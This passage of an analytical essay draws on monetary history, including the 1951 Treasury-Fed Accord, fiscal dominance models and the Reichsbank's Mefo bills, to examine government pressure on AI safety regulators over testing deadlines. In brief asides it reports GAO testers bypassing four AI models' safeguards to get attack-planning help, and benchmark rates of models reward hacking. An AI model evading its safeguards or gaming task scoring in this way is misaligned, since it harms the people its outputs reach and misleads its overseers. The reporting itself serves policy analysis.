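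The Fed informed the Treasury that it would no longer "maintain the existing situation" after 19 February. Staff from both sides met the next day to look for a compromise, led on the Treasury's side by William McChesney Martin, an assistant secretary. On 2 March the committee wrote down its understanding of the deal, and the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee (1951) for 1 and 2 March list the terms:

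- The Treasury would offer to exchange its longest 2.5% bonds for a new 29-year bond at 2.75%, which holders could not sell on the market.
- The Fed would support the price of the old bonds during the exchange, but would spend no more than $200 million and would stop by 15 April 1951.
- After that, the Fed would keep trading orderly without defending any particular price.
- For the rest of 1951, the Fed's board would not approve a change in the discount rate, at which the Fed lends to banks, without consulting the Treasury and having a compelling reason.

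The public statement of 4 March, now known as the Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord, announced only that the two institutions had reached "full accord" on financing the government while keeping money creation to a minimum. The Treasury did not want the limits on the Fed's support in writing, because it feared a leak would undermine confidence in the market.

The Accord did not end the Treasury's influence over the Fed. Martin's side still expected the Fed to help raise money if war were declared, though it promised to keep money creation as low as possible. Edward Nelson, a Fed economist quoted in Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951 and why is it important?*, reads the Accord as a transitional arrangement. The Fed did not break fully with the Treasury until 1953. Even after that, it often let the timing of Treasury borrowing constrain its policy, a practice known as "even keel"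 that lasted until mid-1975, according to *Fiscal Dominance and US Monetary Policy* (2016).

The Accord was an agreement between the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, and it is easier to reopen because Congress did not write it into law. In March 2026 a House task force held a hearing on "Revisiting the Treasury–Fed Accord", where Hoenig testified (Hoenig 2026, *Should There Be a New Treasury–Fed Accord?*).

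### Where the Fed's leverage came from

Hetzel and Leach (2001), in *The Treasury-Fed Accord*, stress that the Fed looked unlikely to win a public confrontation with a president during a war. Inflation helped the Fed because voters could see it in the shops. McCabe told the committee that the financial press, the American Farm Bureau Federation and the Committee for Economic Development, a business group, all seemed to support the Fed.

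Eccles's release of the memorandum worked because the committee already had an agreed account of the meeting. Evans had drafted it before the dispute became public, and the governors had checked it on the morning of 2 February, hours before the White House published Truman's letter. Without the memorandum, the public would have had to choose between the president's word and a former chairman's memory. Eccles could also take the risk because he had kept his seat on the Board after losing the chairmanship.

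Congress's role is harder to assess. Robert Hetzel told Marketplace that once the newspapers had published the Fed's account, the Treasury knew Congress would no longer support it. The Fed had a strong ally in Senator Paul Douglas, whose subcommittee had called in 1950 for the Fed to have primary responsibility for credit. But the senators who telephoned McCabe wanted him to wait, and Congressman Wright Patman wanted public hearings because he was highly critical of the Fed. Congress probably helped the Fed most by being unpredictable. Either side could lose if Congress had to decide, and the committee was more willing than the Treasury to take that risk.

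The Fed also had leverage because the peg depended on its bond purchases, which it could stop without anyone's permission. The Treasury had to refinance about $40 billion of debt between June and December 1951, so it needed to avoid a long dispute that unsettled the market. An overseer that only gives advice has no such leverage. If CAISI stopped testing models, for example, developers could release them untested.

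### Was the wartime accommodation right?

Eccles, who did more than anyone to end the peg, still defended its wartime use in 1951. When the defence programme began, the country had about ten million unemployed people and many idle factories, so extra money could raise production without raising prices much. After Pearl Harbor the government ran deficits of up to $60 billion a year. Eccles argued that it could not have sold that much debt while bond prices were falling. Investors who expect yields to rise have reason to wait, and a credible cap removes that reason. If the Federal Reserve had put price stability ahead of this borrowing, unelected officials would also have been making a decision about how to fight the war.

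The usual reply, that the harm came from having no end date, is largely right. By 1947 the war was over and the budget was in surplus, so the reasons for the peg had gone, but the commitment remained. Wartime policy had also already stored up inflation. In a memorandum of January 1951, McCabe wrote that money created by wartime borrowing "broke loose" once price controls ended. Truman himself had said that the government borrowed too much and taxed too little during the war. Ending the peg in 1945 would have stopped it from adding to the problem, but people would still have had the money created during the war.

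An announced end date also gives investors a reason to sell before support stops, which is why Martin wanted the limits kept secret in 1951. A condition could work better than a date. For example, the Fed could have promised to support bond prices only while the government was running a large war deficit, and to report publicly each year on whether it still was. That rule would have made it much harder for the Treasury to justify the peg in 1947.

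Ukraine shows that a central bank can stop this kind of financing before a war ends. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine suspended its legal ban on central-bank lending to the government for the duration of martial law. The National Bank of Ukraine then bought 400 billion hryvnias (roughly $12 billion) of war bonds directly from the government that year. Whereas the Fed held interest rates down in 1942, the National Bank raised its main rate from 10% to 25% in June 2022, although the government was slow to offer comparable yields on its bonds. Consumer prices rose 26.6% in the year to December 2022, partly because the war had destroyed production and disrupted trade.

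The central bank stopped buying war bonds at the start of 2023. The government turned to foreign aid and to Ukrainian banks. To encourage these banks to buy bonds, the central bank let them count some of the bonds towards their required reserves. In March 2023, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) approved a loan programme designed to avoid further central-bank financing. Inflation fell to about 5% by the end of that year, helped by good harvests and a stable exchange rate.

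Ukraine had advantages that the United States lacked in the 1940s. Foreign governments covered much of its deficit, and the IMF could withhold money if the central bank started buying government bonds again. The Fed's purchases were hard to limit because it had promised to buy at a set price, whereas Ukraine's central bank bought stated amounts that officials and the public could add up.

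## Fiscal dominance as a model of pressure on an AI regulator

The bond peg of 1942 to 1951 was a case of fiscal dominance, in which the government fixes its borrowing first and the central bank has to adjust. In the standard model, from Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace's *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (1981), a government can defeat a central bank by continuing to run deficits, without dismissing the governor or changing a statute. An AI regulator could lose its independence in a similar way if a government kept fixing release dates first and the regulator had to fit its tests around them.

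### Why deficits end in money creation

A government that spends more than it collects in tax can sell bonds or have the central bank create money. Its debt then follows an equation in which every quantity is a share of GDP:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + d − m

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the economy's growth rate. The primary deficit, d, is the deficit before interest payments, and m is the money the central bank creates to pay for spending. Interest adds to the debt, while growth makes existing debt smaller relative to the economy.

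If a government has debt of 100% of GDP, a real interest rate of 4%, growth of 2% and a primary deficit of 2% of GDP, interest net of growth raises its debt to 101.96% of GDP after a year, and the primary deficit raises it to 103.96%. To keep the debt at 100%, the central bank has to create money worth 3.96% of GDP every year.

Suppose the central bank refuses for some years and then gives in. The debt has grown in the meantime, so stabilising it takes more money than before:

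| Years of refusal | Debt (% of GDP) | Money creation then needed each year (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.96 |
| 5 | 121 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 143 | 4.81 |
| 20 | 196 | 5.84 |

The central bank eventually has to give in only because lenders will not hold unlimited government debt. Willem Buiter's *Comment on T. J. Sargent and N. Wallace* traced the result to the budget constraint, a limit on how much debt per person the private sector will hold, and a government that moves first. Once debt reaches that limit, the government cannot sell more bonds, so if it still refuses to close its deficit, it must either default or have the central bank pay.

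How much inflation new money causes depends on how much money the public wants to hold. If people and banks go on holding interest-free money worth 10% of GDP, raising 3.96% of GDP from new money takes inflation of about 62% a year, and raising 4.81% takes about 89%. In practice people hold less money when prices rise quickly, so the true rates would be higher. A central bank that fights inflation now, without help from the government, therefore gets more of it later. In the paper's most extreme example, inflation also rises at once, because people expect the later inflation and try to get rid of their money early. Werning's (2024) *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* offers a variant of that example that strengthens the conclusions.

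The result holds only if the interest rate exceeds the growth rate. With a real interest rate of 1% and growth of 2%, the same government could run a primary deficit of nearly 1% of GDP forever without its debt ratio rising. The effect may also be small in practice. Dotsey (1996), in *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, fitted a model to the American economy and found that monetary policies that react to the level of debt lead to much the same inflation as policies that ignore it.

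### Who gives in first

The equation does not determine who has to give in. If the government raised taxes or cut spending enough, the debt would stabilise without any new money. Wallace compared the conflict to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but a crash (here, a default) is the worst result for both. A driver who convinces the other that he is unable to swerve wins.

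If the government commits first to its deficits, the central bank must either create money or let the government default, and it will probably create the money. If the central bank commits first to creating no money, the government must either run a surplus or default.

Sargent applied Wallace's idea to the Reagan administration in a 1986 article for the San Francisco Fed, describing a game among the administration, Congress and the Fed. The administration cut taxes and wanted the Fed not to finance the resulting deficits, so that Congress would have to cut spending. Congress could refuse and wait for the administration to raise taxes again. If neither gave in, the Fed would have to finance the deficits. Debt kept growing, which Sargent took as a sign that the game was not over.

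In his account, the Fed partly gave in twice. In August 1982 it eased policy because Mexico's debt crisis threatened American financial stability. In early 1985 it lowered interest rates to bring down the dollar, whose strength had led to demands for protection against imports. Both pressures came partly from the game, since large deficits and tight money had kept interest rates high.

A central bank that sets its policy before the government does may still be forced to accept inflation. Barthélemy and Plantin (2019), in *Fiscal and Monetary Regimes*, modelled a central bank that moves first in every period. The government can let its debt grow until it would rather default than repay from taxes, and the central bank then accepts inflation to prevent the default. Barthélemy and Plantin conclude that American public finances since 2008 best fit a model in which the fiscal authority moves first.

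They also found that the conflict is a true game of chicken only when the cost of a default rises faster and faster with its size. If every default has the same large cost, regardless of size, a concession by one side can make the other more willing to concede, because a modest further sacrifice then avoids the whole cost.

Reputation can help the central bank as well. In a model by Loewy (1983), neither side knows the other's preferences, and a policymaker gains credibility by sticking to one policy.

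### A fixed release date in place of a fixed deficit

Under "strategic dominance", the AI counterpart of fiscal dominance, the government sets a target for speed and the regulator has to adjust its standards to it. The term has no established use in this sense, and game theorists already use it for a strategy that beats another whatever the opponents do. The nearest published idea is Abiri's Regulation Sacrifice, but that is a belief about what national security requires, whereas strategic dominance is a relation between two institutions in which the regulator always adjusts to the government.

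The speed target could be a release date or a lead over China. President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), makes the lead a goal on the grounds that American leadership in AI will bring security and "dominance across many domains".

A fixed release date limits testing to the time left after the developer hands over the model. Suppose a regulator's standard requires 1,800 days of work by testers, and it has 20 testers, so testing takes 90 days. If the government allows only 30 days, the regulator needs 60 testers or has to drop two-thirds of the tests. If the developer then delivers the model ten days late and the release date stays the same, 20 days remain and the regulator needs 90 testers. More staff would not always help, since some tests involve watching a model for a long time.

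The regulator can still claim to have tested the model, and nobody has told it to lower its standard. The government can make the date hard to move by announcing it early, as the Treasury did with its borrowing terms in the years before 1951. The regulator can try to commit first, for example by publishing the tests and pass marks before a developer finishes the model.

### The executive order of June 2026

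The closest American example concerns the voluntary testing scheme for frontier models. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that a draft order in May 2026 would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release, while some AI companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases.

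Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reported that he said the United States was "leading China" and "leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a new version on 2 June with a limit of 30 days.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts, lists only one other notable difference: agencies now consult NIST's director through the Commerce secretary instead of directly. The developer's 30 days run until it gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, so the government may have the model for longer than that before the public does.

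Officials had a reason for wanting a long period. A former official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that the order was meant to allow more thorough testing than earlier evaluations, which had relied heavily on help and explanation from the companies. Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for the delay, and did not say that agencies could now do the same tests in a third of the time.

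This only partly looks like strategic dominance, because the 90-day period was just a proposal and no independent regulator had set it. A shorter period may also bring in more developers, since the scheme is voluntary and the order rules out mandatory licensing. A 30-day period that covers every major model could easily be worth more than a 90-day period that covers half of them.

### Signs to look for

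An outsider who suspects strategic dominance could look for several patterns:

- Standards change after news about a rival, without any new test results.
- The government sets the deadline before the tests exist. The June order already contained the 30-day limit when it gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified benchmarks. Governments have imposed deadlines on nuclear licensing too.
- Standards loosen when the lead looks short but do not tighten when it looks long. In May 2026 Trump used the American lead as a reason for less testing, although in the race model a larger lead lets the leader be more careful.
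- The regulator's work grows while its money and staff do not. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.
- Release dates do not move when a test fails or runs late.

Anthropic recently did the opposite. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay of its latest frontier model so that researchers could develop new protections. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic adjusted the release date to the standard, but this was its own decision, so it is no evidence of what would happen if a regulator asked for six weeks and the government objected.

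### Where the analogy fails

An AI regulator is in a stronger position than a central bank in one respect, because no budget equation forces it to give in. If a central bank refuses to finance deficits for ten years, the debt grows and the bank eventually has to create more money. A regulator that blocks a model for a year does not have to make a bigger concession later. The government can claim that China will get ahead, but the regulator can dispute that forecast.

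The missing equation also weakens the regulator. Unlike a central bank, it cannot leave the government unable to pay its bills. If the law lets the government allow a release anyway, or ask another agency for approval, the government has little reason to give in. The game of chicken requires an outcome that both sides fear, and a regulator can create one only if its refusal has legal force, so that the government would have to break the law publicly to ignore it.

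Over time the two cases may become more alike. Defence agencies could build systems around the next model, and companies could borrow heavily against the revenue they expect from it. Each new commitment would make a later refusal more damaging, much as a government's growing debt does in Barthélemy and Plantin's model. A regulator that objects before the contracts are in place would have a better chance of winning.

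Another difference is that the public sees no effect when an AI regulator gives in to pressure. Visible inflation helped the Fed in its 1951 dispute with the Treasury, but consumer prices don't change when an AI regulator drops a test.

Direct tests of models give only a rough idea of the danger. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan attacks. They bypassed each model's safeguards in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). But the office acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the platforms. The results also cannot yet be compared over time, as monthly inflation figures can.

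Some companies are trying to measure the danger from AI models better. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with the chip maker NVIDIA. One measures reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. The best models did this in 0.7% to 9.5% of cases. Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and publishes the results, but it also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories. A tracker like this could show that models are getting more dangerous, but not whether a relaxed standard was the cause.

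Public support is hard for a regulator to use when the public has no measure of AI risk. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But these voters cannot object to a lower safety threshold they never hear about. A regulator in this position would gain a lot from having to publish its standards, each change to them, and its own estimate of the added risk, because that would make it harder for the government to ask for quiet favours and for the regulator to grant them.

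The current scheme makes it easy to change standards quietly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the Director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standards and makes the final decision on which models meet them, with no outside check. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. If that is right, the government has stopped publishing one of the few measurements that could have shown the harm from such changes.

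The harm from AI may also be irreversible. The Fed gave in for nine years and still regained control of monetary policy. But a developer can never recover every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them or a foreign state has stolen them. A pandemic that began with a model's help would be worse than either. The regulator therefore has a stronger reason than the Fed had to refuse early. If it makes a bad concession, it cannot rely on the resulting harm to win back public support in time to undo the damage.

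This applies more to some releases than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it. A sensible regulator would concede time on such a limited release and hold firm on published weights, which cannot be recalled.

The government can also appeal to irreversibility, because officials say that losing to China would be irreversible too. If a rival's lead became permanent, a delay that caused it would be as irreversible as a leaked model. But the government's claim is weaker, because the harm from a one-month delay is limited to what a rival can do in that month, and the government can usually release the model afterwards. The government therefore has to show that this particular month matters, for example because the model would help defenders stop a known Chinese cyber capability.

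### Dominance or a good reason

A regulator may have a good reason to change its standards, even when the change looks just like surrender. Better tools might make a test faster, or new evidence might show that a feared capability is harmless. News about a rival can also be a good reason. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model as dangerous as an American one, keeping the American model off the market prevents less harm than before. The regulator can fairly relax the rule for the American model, but the Chinese release doesn't justify relaxing rules on capabilities the Chinese model lacks.

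A single changed standard proves little about whether an AI regulator is independent. Sargent made a similar point about deficits, since any run of deficits is consistent with sound finances if large enough surpluses follow. Dotsey's finding also suggests that the outcome alone may not show who is in control.

Internal records are more useful than outcomes for detecting dominance. The most telling evidence would be whether the regulator's technical staff recommended the change before the government fixed the date, and whether they recorded a reason that someone could check. If the staff estimated that a test needed 90 days and the agency then approved 30 with no new analysis, that would point strongly to dominance. A staff paper showing that a 30-day test caught nearly everything a 90-day test did would be evidence against it.

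Over several years, an outsider could also compare changes in the standards with news about test results and about China. If the standards followed the test results, and became stricter whenever the lead over China grew, the regulator would probably be exercising its own judgement. This comparison needs many decisions, and the American scheme has had only a few so far.

The agencies' estimates of how long the classified tests take would be the decisive evidence on the 90 and 30 days, but those estimates are not public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

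## The Reichsbank under rearmament and the Bundesbank that followed

Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, lost its independence to a rearming government and, unlike the Fed, never regained it. Adolf Hitler's government rewrote the bank's charter three times between 1933 and 1939. Well before the last rewrite, the bank had lost control of the money supply through a financing device introduced by its own president, Hjalmar Schacht. After the Second World War, West Germany created the Bundesbank, which governments challenged several times but found much harder to influence.

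### An independent bank and the hyperinflation

Under the Reichsbank's founding law of 1875, the chancellor headed the bank and could give it orders. The bank was still fairly independent in practice, since chancellors used this power only twice before 1914, according to Simon Mee in *In Search of the Reichsbank*.

The law of May 1922 gave the Reichsbank's directorate, its board of executives, sole control over monetary policy but set no limit on lending to the government. The Allied powers had demanded an independent Reichsbank in return for a pause in reparations, the payments Germany owed after the First World War. In June the Allied commission that supervised reparations complained that the bank could still choose to finance the government.

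The bank's president, Rudolf Havenstein, kept financing it. He saw himself as a civil servant with a duty to the state, and he blamed reparations for the inflation. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, after Germany fell behind on its payments. The Reichsbank created the money the government used to support workers striking against the occupation. On 11 November 1923 a one-kilogram loaf of bread cost 428 billion marks.

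Ministers tried for months to make Reichsbank president Havenstein resign, but he refused to leave before 1924, and the 1922 law gave them no way to dismiss him. He died in office on 20 November 1923. The worst inflation in German history therefore happened under a legally independent central bank, and Havenstein's job security probably prolonged it.

Recent research partly defends Havenstein. The Bundesbank commissioned *From the Reichsbank to the Bundesbank* (Brechtken and Loose, 2024), a collection by outside historians, and says it had no influence on the content. In it, the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl argues that Havenstein had no realistic way to refuse during the Ruhr conflict, because Germans would have accused the Reichsbank of stabbing the country in the back. After the government gave up the struggle in September 1923, the Reichsbank announced that it would stop buying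 Treasury bills on a set date in November, and it did. This defence is weaker for 1922, because Mee dates the start of the hyperinflation to June of that year, seven months before troops entered the Ruhr.

The Bank Act of 30 August 1924, which accompanied a new reparations settlement, closed the gaps. It called the Reichsbank "a bank independent of the Reich government" and added several safeguards:

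- a strict cap on lending to the government, set at a small amount
- a general council of seven Germans and seven foreigners, which elected the bank's president and could dismiss him
- a foreign commissioner, who could stop the printing of banknotes
- a duty to hold gold or foreign currency worth 40% of the notes in circulation

### Rewriting the charter

Germany first removed the foreigners who helped oversee the Reichsbank. Under the 1930 reparations settlement, Germans took over all the seats on the general council and the post of commissioner was abolished. The German head of state also gained a veto over the appointment and dismissal of the bank's president and directors.

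In exchange, Germany accepted treaty limits on changing the statute, which Mosler (1937) explains in the German law-journal article *Die Änderungen im Statut der Deutschen Reichsbahn und Reichsbank*. The government had to submit any change to the act's essential provisions to the board of the Bank for International Settlements, the new institution that handled reparations. If the board thought the change broke the settlement, it could take Germany to an international tribunal. These limits did not save the general council in 1933, because reparations had ended the year before and the creditors no longer had payments to protect.

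The law of 27 October 1933 abolished the Reichsbank's general council. The head of state now appointed the bank's president, after hearing the directorate's opinion, and appointed the directors on the president's nomination. Hitler acquired these powers when he became head of state in August 1934. The government still had no legal right to tell the bank what to do.

The law of 10 February 1937 gave Hitler that authority by placing the directorate directly under him. Until then the bank could decline government business, but now it had to carry out all the government's banking business that the act permitted. Mosler, who wrote in the regime's terms, presented the law as Germany's release from the Treaty of Versailles. He also claimed that the bank remained independent of the state's need for money, since the needs of trade determined how many notes it issued. By then the bank already held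 billions of Reichsmarks of disguised government debt.

The last change was the law of 15 June 1939. It required the Reichsbank to support the government's policies while protecting the currency, and put the directorate under Hitler's instructions and supervision. It also let him decide how much the bank could lend the government, ending the 1924 cap. According to Mee, the government had passed the law in secret early that year and waited until June to announce it because it worried about public opinion.

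### How Mefo bills became money

The cap on lending to the government was still in force when rearmament began, so Schacht and his officials found a way around it. The Reichsbank could lawfully buy bills of exchange that arose from trade. A bill of exchange is a written order to pay a fixed sum on a set date. The supplier draws it up, and the customer "accepts" it by signing, which creates an obligation to pay. A holder who wants cash earlier can sell the bill to a bank for slightly less than its face value, which is called discounting.

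In 1934 the Reichsbank applied this to weapons. Leading industrial companies put money into a dummy firm, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Society for Metallurgical Research), or Mefo for short. Reichsbank officials signed on its behalf. The scheme then ran as follows:

1. An arms maker delivered goods to the state.
2. The arms maker drew a bill on Mefo for the price, and Mefo accepted it. The government guaranteed the payment.
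3. The arms maker kept the bill, which paid interest, or sold it to a bank.
4. Anyone who held the bill and wanted cash could take it to the Reichsbank, which had promised to buy it.
5. The bill nominally fell due within three months, but Mefo could renew it for up to five years.

On paper the debtor was a company, so the bills counted as trade credit and never appeared in the government's statement of its debts.

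The Reichsbank's promise to pay cash for the bills at any time made them close to money. Suppose an arms maker sells a bill for 100,000 Reichsmarks to a commercial bank. While the bank keeps the bill, existing savings pay for the weapons. When the bank presents it, the Reichsbank pays with newly created money. The holders therefore decided how much money the Reichsbank created, much as American investors later did under the Fed's bond peg.

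Officials tried to limit how many bills holders cashed in. The bills paid 5% to make them worth keeping, and under internal guidelines, staff were to buy one only from a holder with an undeniable need for cash. Ritschl finds that holders cashed in most of the bills anyway. The directors' figures for the end of 1938 show a more even split, with about 6 billion Reichsmarks of bills at the Reichsbank and about 6 billion outside it. Either way, the bank had created several billion Reichsmarks for rearmament.

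The best available breakdown by year comes from an online forum thread, *Germany follows the Goering stratgy in 1940 and 1941*, which attributes it to Schacht. The thread is a weak source, but the breakdown's total matches the 12 billion in the directors' figures.

| Period | New Mefo bills (billion Reichsmarks) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 1935 | 2.72 | 4.86 |
| 1936 | 4.45 | 9.31 |
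| 1937 to March 1938 | 2.69 | 12.00 |

Mefo bills paid for about half of Germany's weapons purchases between 1934 and 1936, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler with Reichsbank President Hjalmar Schacht*. Ritschl estimates that they made up around 70% of public debt in the years when Mefo issued them.

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, before Hitler took power, the Reichsbank under Hans Luther prepared similar bills to pay for public works, structured to look like trade credit. Ritschl describes them as "right at the edge of legality". With six million Germans out of work, few people would have objected to the purpose. But the Nazi government could then use the same method to pay for rearmament. An AI regulator that creates a fast track for defensive cybersecurity tools, for example, would run the same risk, because a later government could use it for other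 models.

### The memorandum of January 1939

The scheme caused little visible inflation while Germany had idle workers and factories. After the country reached full employment in 1936, more spending mainly pushed up wages and prices or, where the state controlled prices, lowered the quality of goods. Schacht pressed the government to stop issuing Mefo bills and start repaying them, and threatened to resign. The government issued no more after March 1938 but repaid only a little.

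The Reich turned to ordinary borrowing instead, until investors would no longer buy all the debt it offered. In January 1939 Schacht telegraphed Hitler that the public had not bought 415 million Reichsmarks of a 1.5 billion loan. Hitler had already asked him, on 2 January, to cover the gap between spending and revenue with Reichsbank credit.

All the directors signed the reply, a confidential memorandum dated 7 January, although normally only the president and vice president signed such letters. Schacht (1939) and his colleagues told Hitler that "unlimited growth of the government expenditures" was bringing the state close to bankruptcy and undermining the currency. Notes in circulation had risen from 3.6 billion Reichsmarks at the start of 1933 to 5.3 billion in March 1938. By the end of 1938 they had reached 8.2 billion, a larger rise in ten months than in the previous five years. The 8.2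 billion excludes another 2 billion for Austria and the Sudetenland, which Germany had annexed that year.

The directors asked the government to spend only what it could raise from taxes and from loans that did not upset the capital market. They also asked that the finance minister regain full control of public spending, that price and wage controls be made to work, and that the Reichsbank alone decide how the government used the money and capital markets.

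They also admitted that they were in a poor position to refuse. If the finance minister ran short and withdrew money from the institutions that held Mefo bills, those institutions would present the bills for payment, and the Reichsbank would have to print the money it had promised. About 3 billion Reichsmarks of bills were due in 1939, and the government could not pay them.

The letter contained no moral objection to rearmament. The directors wrote that they had "gladly cooperated to attain the great goal", and that Germany's foreign policy could succeed only if it rebuilt its armed forces.

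In Mee's account, Hitler read the memorandum on 19 January and flew into a rage. The next day he dismissed Schacht, Vice President Friedrich Dreyse and Ernst Hülse, a director. The dismissal letters cited the banking act, under which the general council had once held the power to dismiss the bank's president. Hitler replaced Schacht with Walther Funk, who remained economics minister. The chancellery had sent Funk a copy of the memorandum six days earlier. *Schacht Dismissed* (1939), a report in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard, shows how the regime presented the change, with Hitler thanking Schacht warmly for his services and ordering Funk to make the bank unconditionally subject to the state.

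Two of the directors Hitler had not dismissed, Wilhelm Vocke and Karl Blessing, had to press for permission to leave, and they left in February. Emil Puhl, another signatory, stayed and ran the bank's daily business. During the war the Reichsbank stored and sold gold from the extermination camps, including gold taken from victims' teeth. Nuremberg judges sentenced Funk to life in prison and Puhl to five years.

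The American central bankers who defied Truman in 1951 had an agreed memorandum too, but they also had newspapers that would print it and a Congress that the president could not dismiss. Schacht and his colleagues could write only to Hitler, who could dismiss them for protesting without facing any consequences himself.

### Schacht's part

Schacht had used the Reichsbank's independence when he wanted to. As its president in December 1929, he published an open letter attacking the elected government's finances. He then agreed to help with a loan the government urgently needed only if a law was passed to reduce its debts. The finance minister, Rudolf Hilferding, resigned in protest. Social Democrats, whose party had supported the bank's independence, began to call Schacht a second government.

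Schacht resigned from the Reichsbank in 1930, supported the Nazis' rise and returned in 1933. When Hitler asked what the bank could contribute to job creation and rearmament, Schacht replied, "Any amount, my Führer". In 1934 he also became acting economics minister, so the head of a supposedly independent bank sat in the cabinet whose spending he was financing. Vocke remembered him saying of Hitler, "I will steer him!" Mee reports the historian Simone Reinhardt's explanation that Schacht thought a central bank needed independence from irresponsible democratic politicians, but not from a dictator whom experts could guide.

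Reichsbank president Hjalmar Schacht issued Mefo bills willingly. He shared Hitler's aims in the early years, and no one had to rewrite the law to get his help. By the time he objected to the amount of the bills, though not their purpose, others held half of them. The 1933 rewrite of the bank's charter mattered less in 1934 than in 1939, when the directors finally said no and Hitler could replace them.

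The other directors' responsibility is less clear. In the 1960s Schacht claimed the directorate had approved Mefo bills unanimously, but Vocke said he alone had opposed them. The minutes have not survived. Vocke later defended the bills as legal at least three times, and reportedly said the bank could not sit "with hands in its lap" during mass unemployment.

At his Nuremberg trial, Schacht said the directors had written the memorandum to force their own departure, because the Munich Agreement of September 1938 had convinced them that war was coming. Hülse gave a similar account. As a defendant, Schacht had an obvious motive to say this, and a July 1940 newsreel had shown him eagerly greeting Hitler on Hitler's return from the victory over France. But the earliest surviving draft of the memorandum dates from 3 October 1938, days after Munich. The tribunal acquitted Schacht.

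### The central bank after the war

By 1944 the German money supply had grown about tenfold since the Nazis took power, and in 1948 the Western Allies replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark. The same year they set up the Bank deutscher Länder (Bank of the German States), which Vocke ran. An Allied commission could give the bank instructions, but German politicians could not. Ritschl thinks it was perhaps the most independent central bank in German history. The Allies gave up their right to instruct the bank in 1951, and the constitution required a permanent federal bank to replace it, so West German politicians had to decide how much independence to give the new bank.

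Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly criticized the bank before they had finished. In May 1956 the bank raised its discount rate to 5.5% to cool a boom. On 23 May Adenauer told industrialists in Cologne that the increase would fall like a guillotine on ordinary people, and complained that the bank answered to neither parliament nor government. His economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, and finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, had supported the increase. Most newspapers sided with the bank, which kept the rate at 5.5% until September.

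The Bundesbank Act of July 1957 gave Adenauer little of the control over the bank that he might have wanted. Section 3 made safeguarding the currency the bank's task. Section 12 required it to support the government's general economic policy, but only as far as that task allowed, and made it independent of government instructions in using its powers. Under section 13, ministers could attend meetings of the bank's council, propose motions and ask it to postpone a decision for up to two weeks, but they could not vote.

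No government is known to have formally used the power to delay. This is unsurprising, because investors would have seen a delay as a sign of conflict between the government and the bank, and the council could have passed the same decision two weeks later. Parliament showed that it could change the statute when it removed the power in a law that prepared the bank for the euro. The Bundesbank's English translation of the act lists that law as the sixth amending act, dated 22 December 1997.

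Adenauer did get a new central bank president when Blessing replaced Vocke in January 1958. Vocke was nearly 72, so his age is enough to explain the change, but everyone would have noticed that he had also been the chancellor's opponent.

### The gold dispute of 1997

In May 1997 the government made its most serious attempt to use the Bundesbank's money. To join the euro, Germany had to keep that year's budget deficit to about 3% of GDP, and Finance Minister Theo Waigel was struggling to do so. The Bundesbank valued its gold far below the market price, so recording a higher value would create a large paper profit that the bank could pay to the government. Waigel planned to change the law so that the money would arrive in 1997.

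The 1957 act did not directly forbid this kind of request. The plan left interest rates alone, and a new valuation was due anyway once the euro began. On 28 May the Bundesbank's council published a statement opposing the plan as an interference with its independence that would damage confidence in the new currency. Most newspapers and the public supported the bank's president, Hans Tietmeyer, and journalists mocked the plan as "Operation Goldfinger". Within a week the two sides agreed that the bank would revalue some reserves but that the government would receive the profit in 1998, too late to reduce the 1997 deficit, which counted towards qualifying for the euro.

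The Bundesbank got its way on the timing, which was the point Waigel needed to win. The government still got the money and used most of it to pay off old debt.

### Public support or the statute

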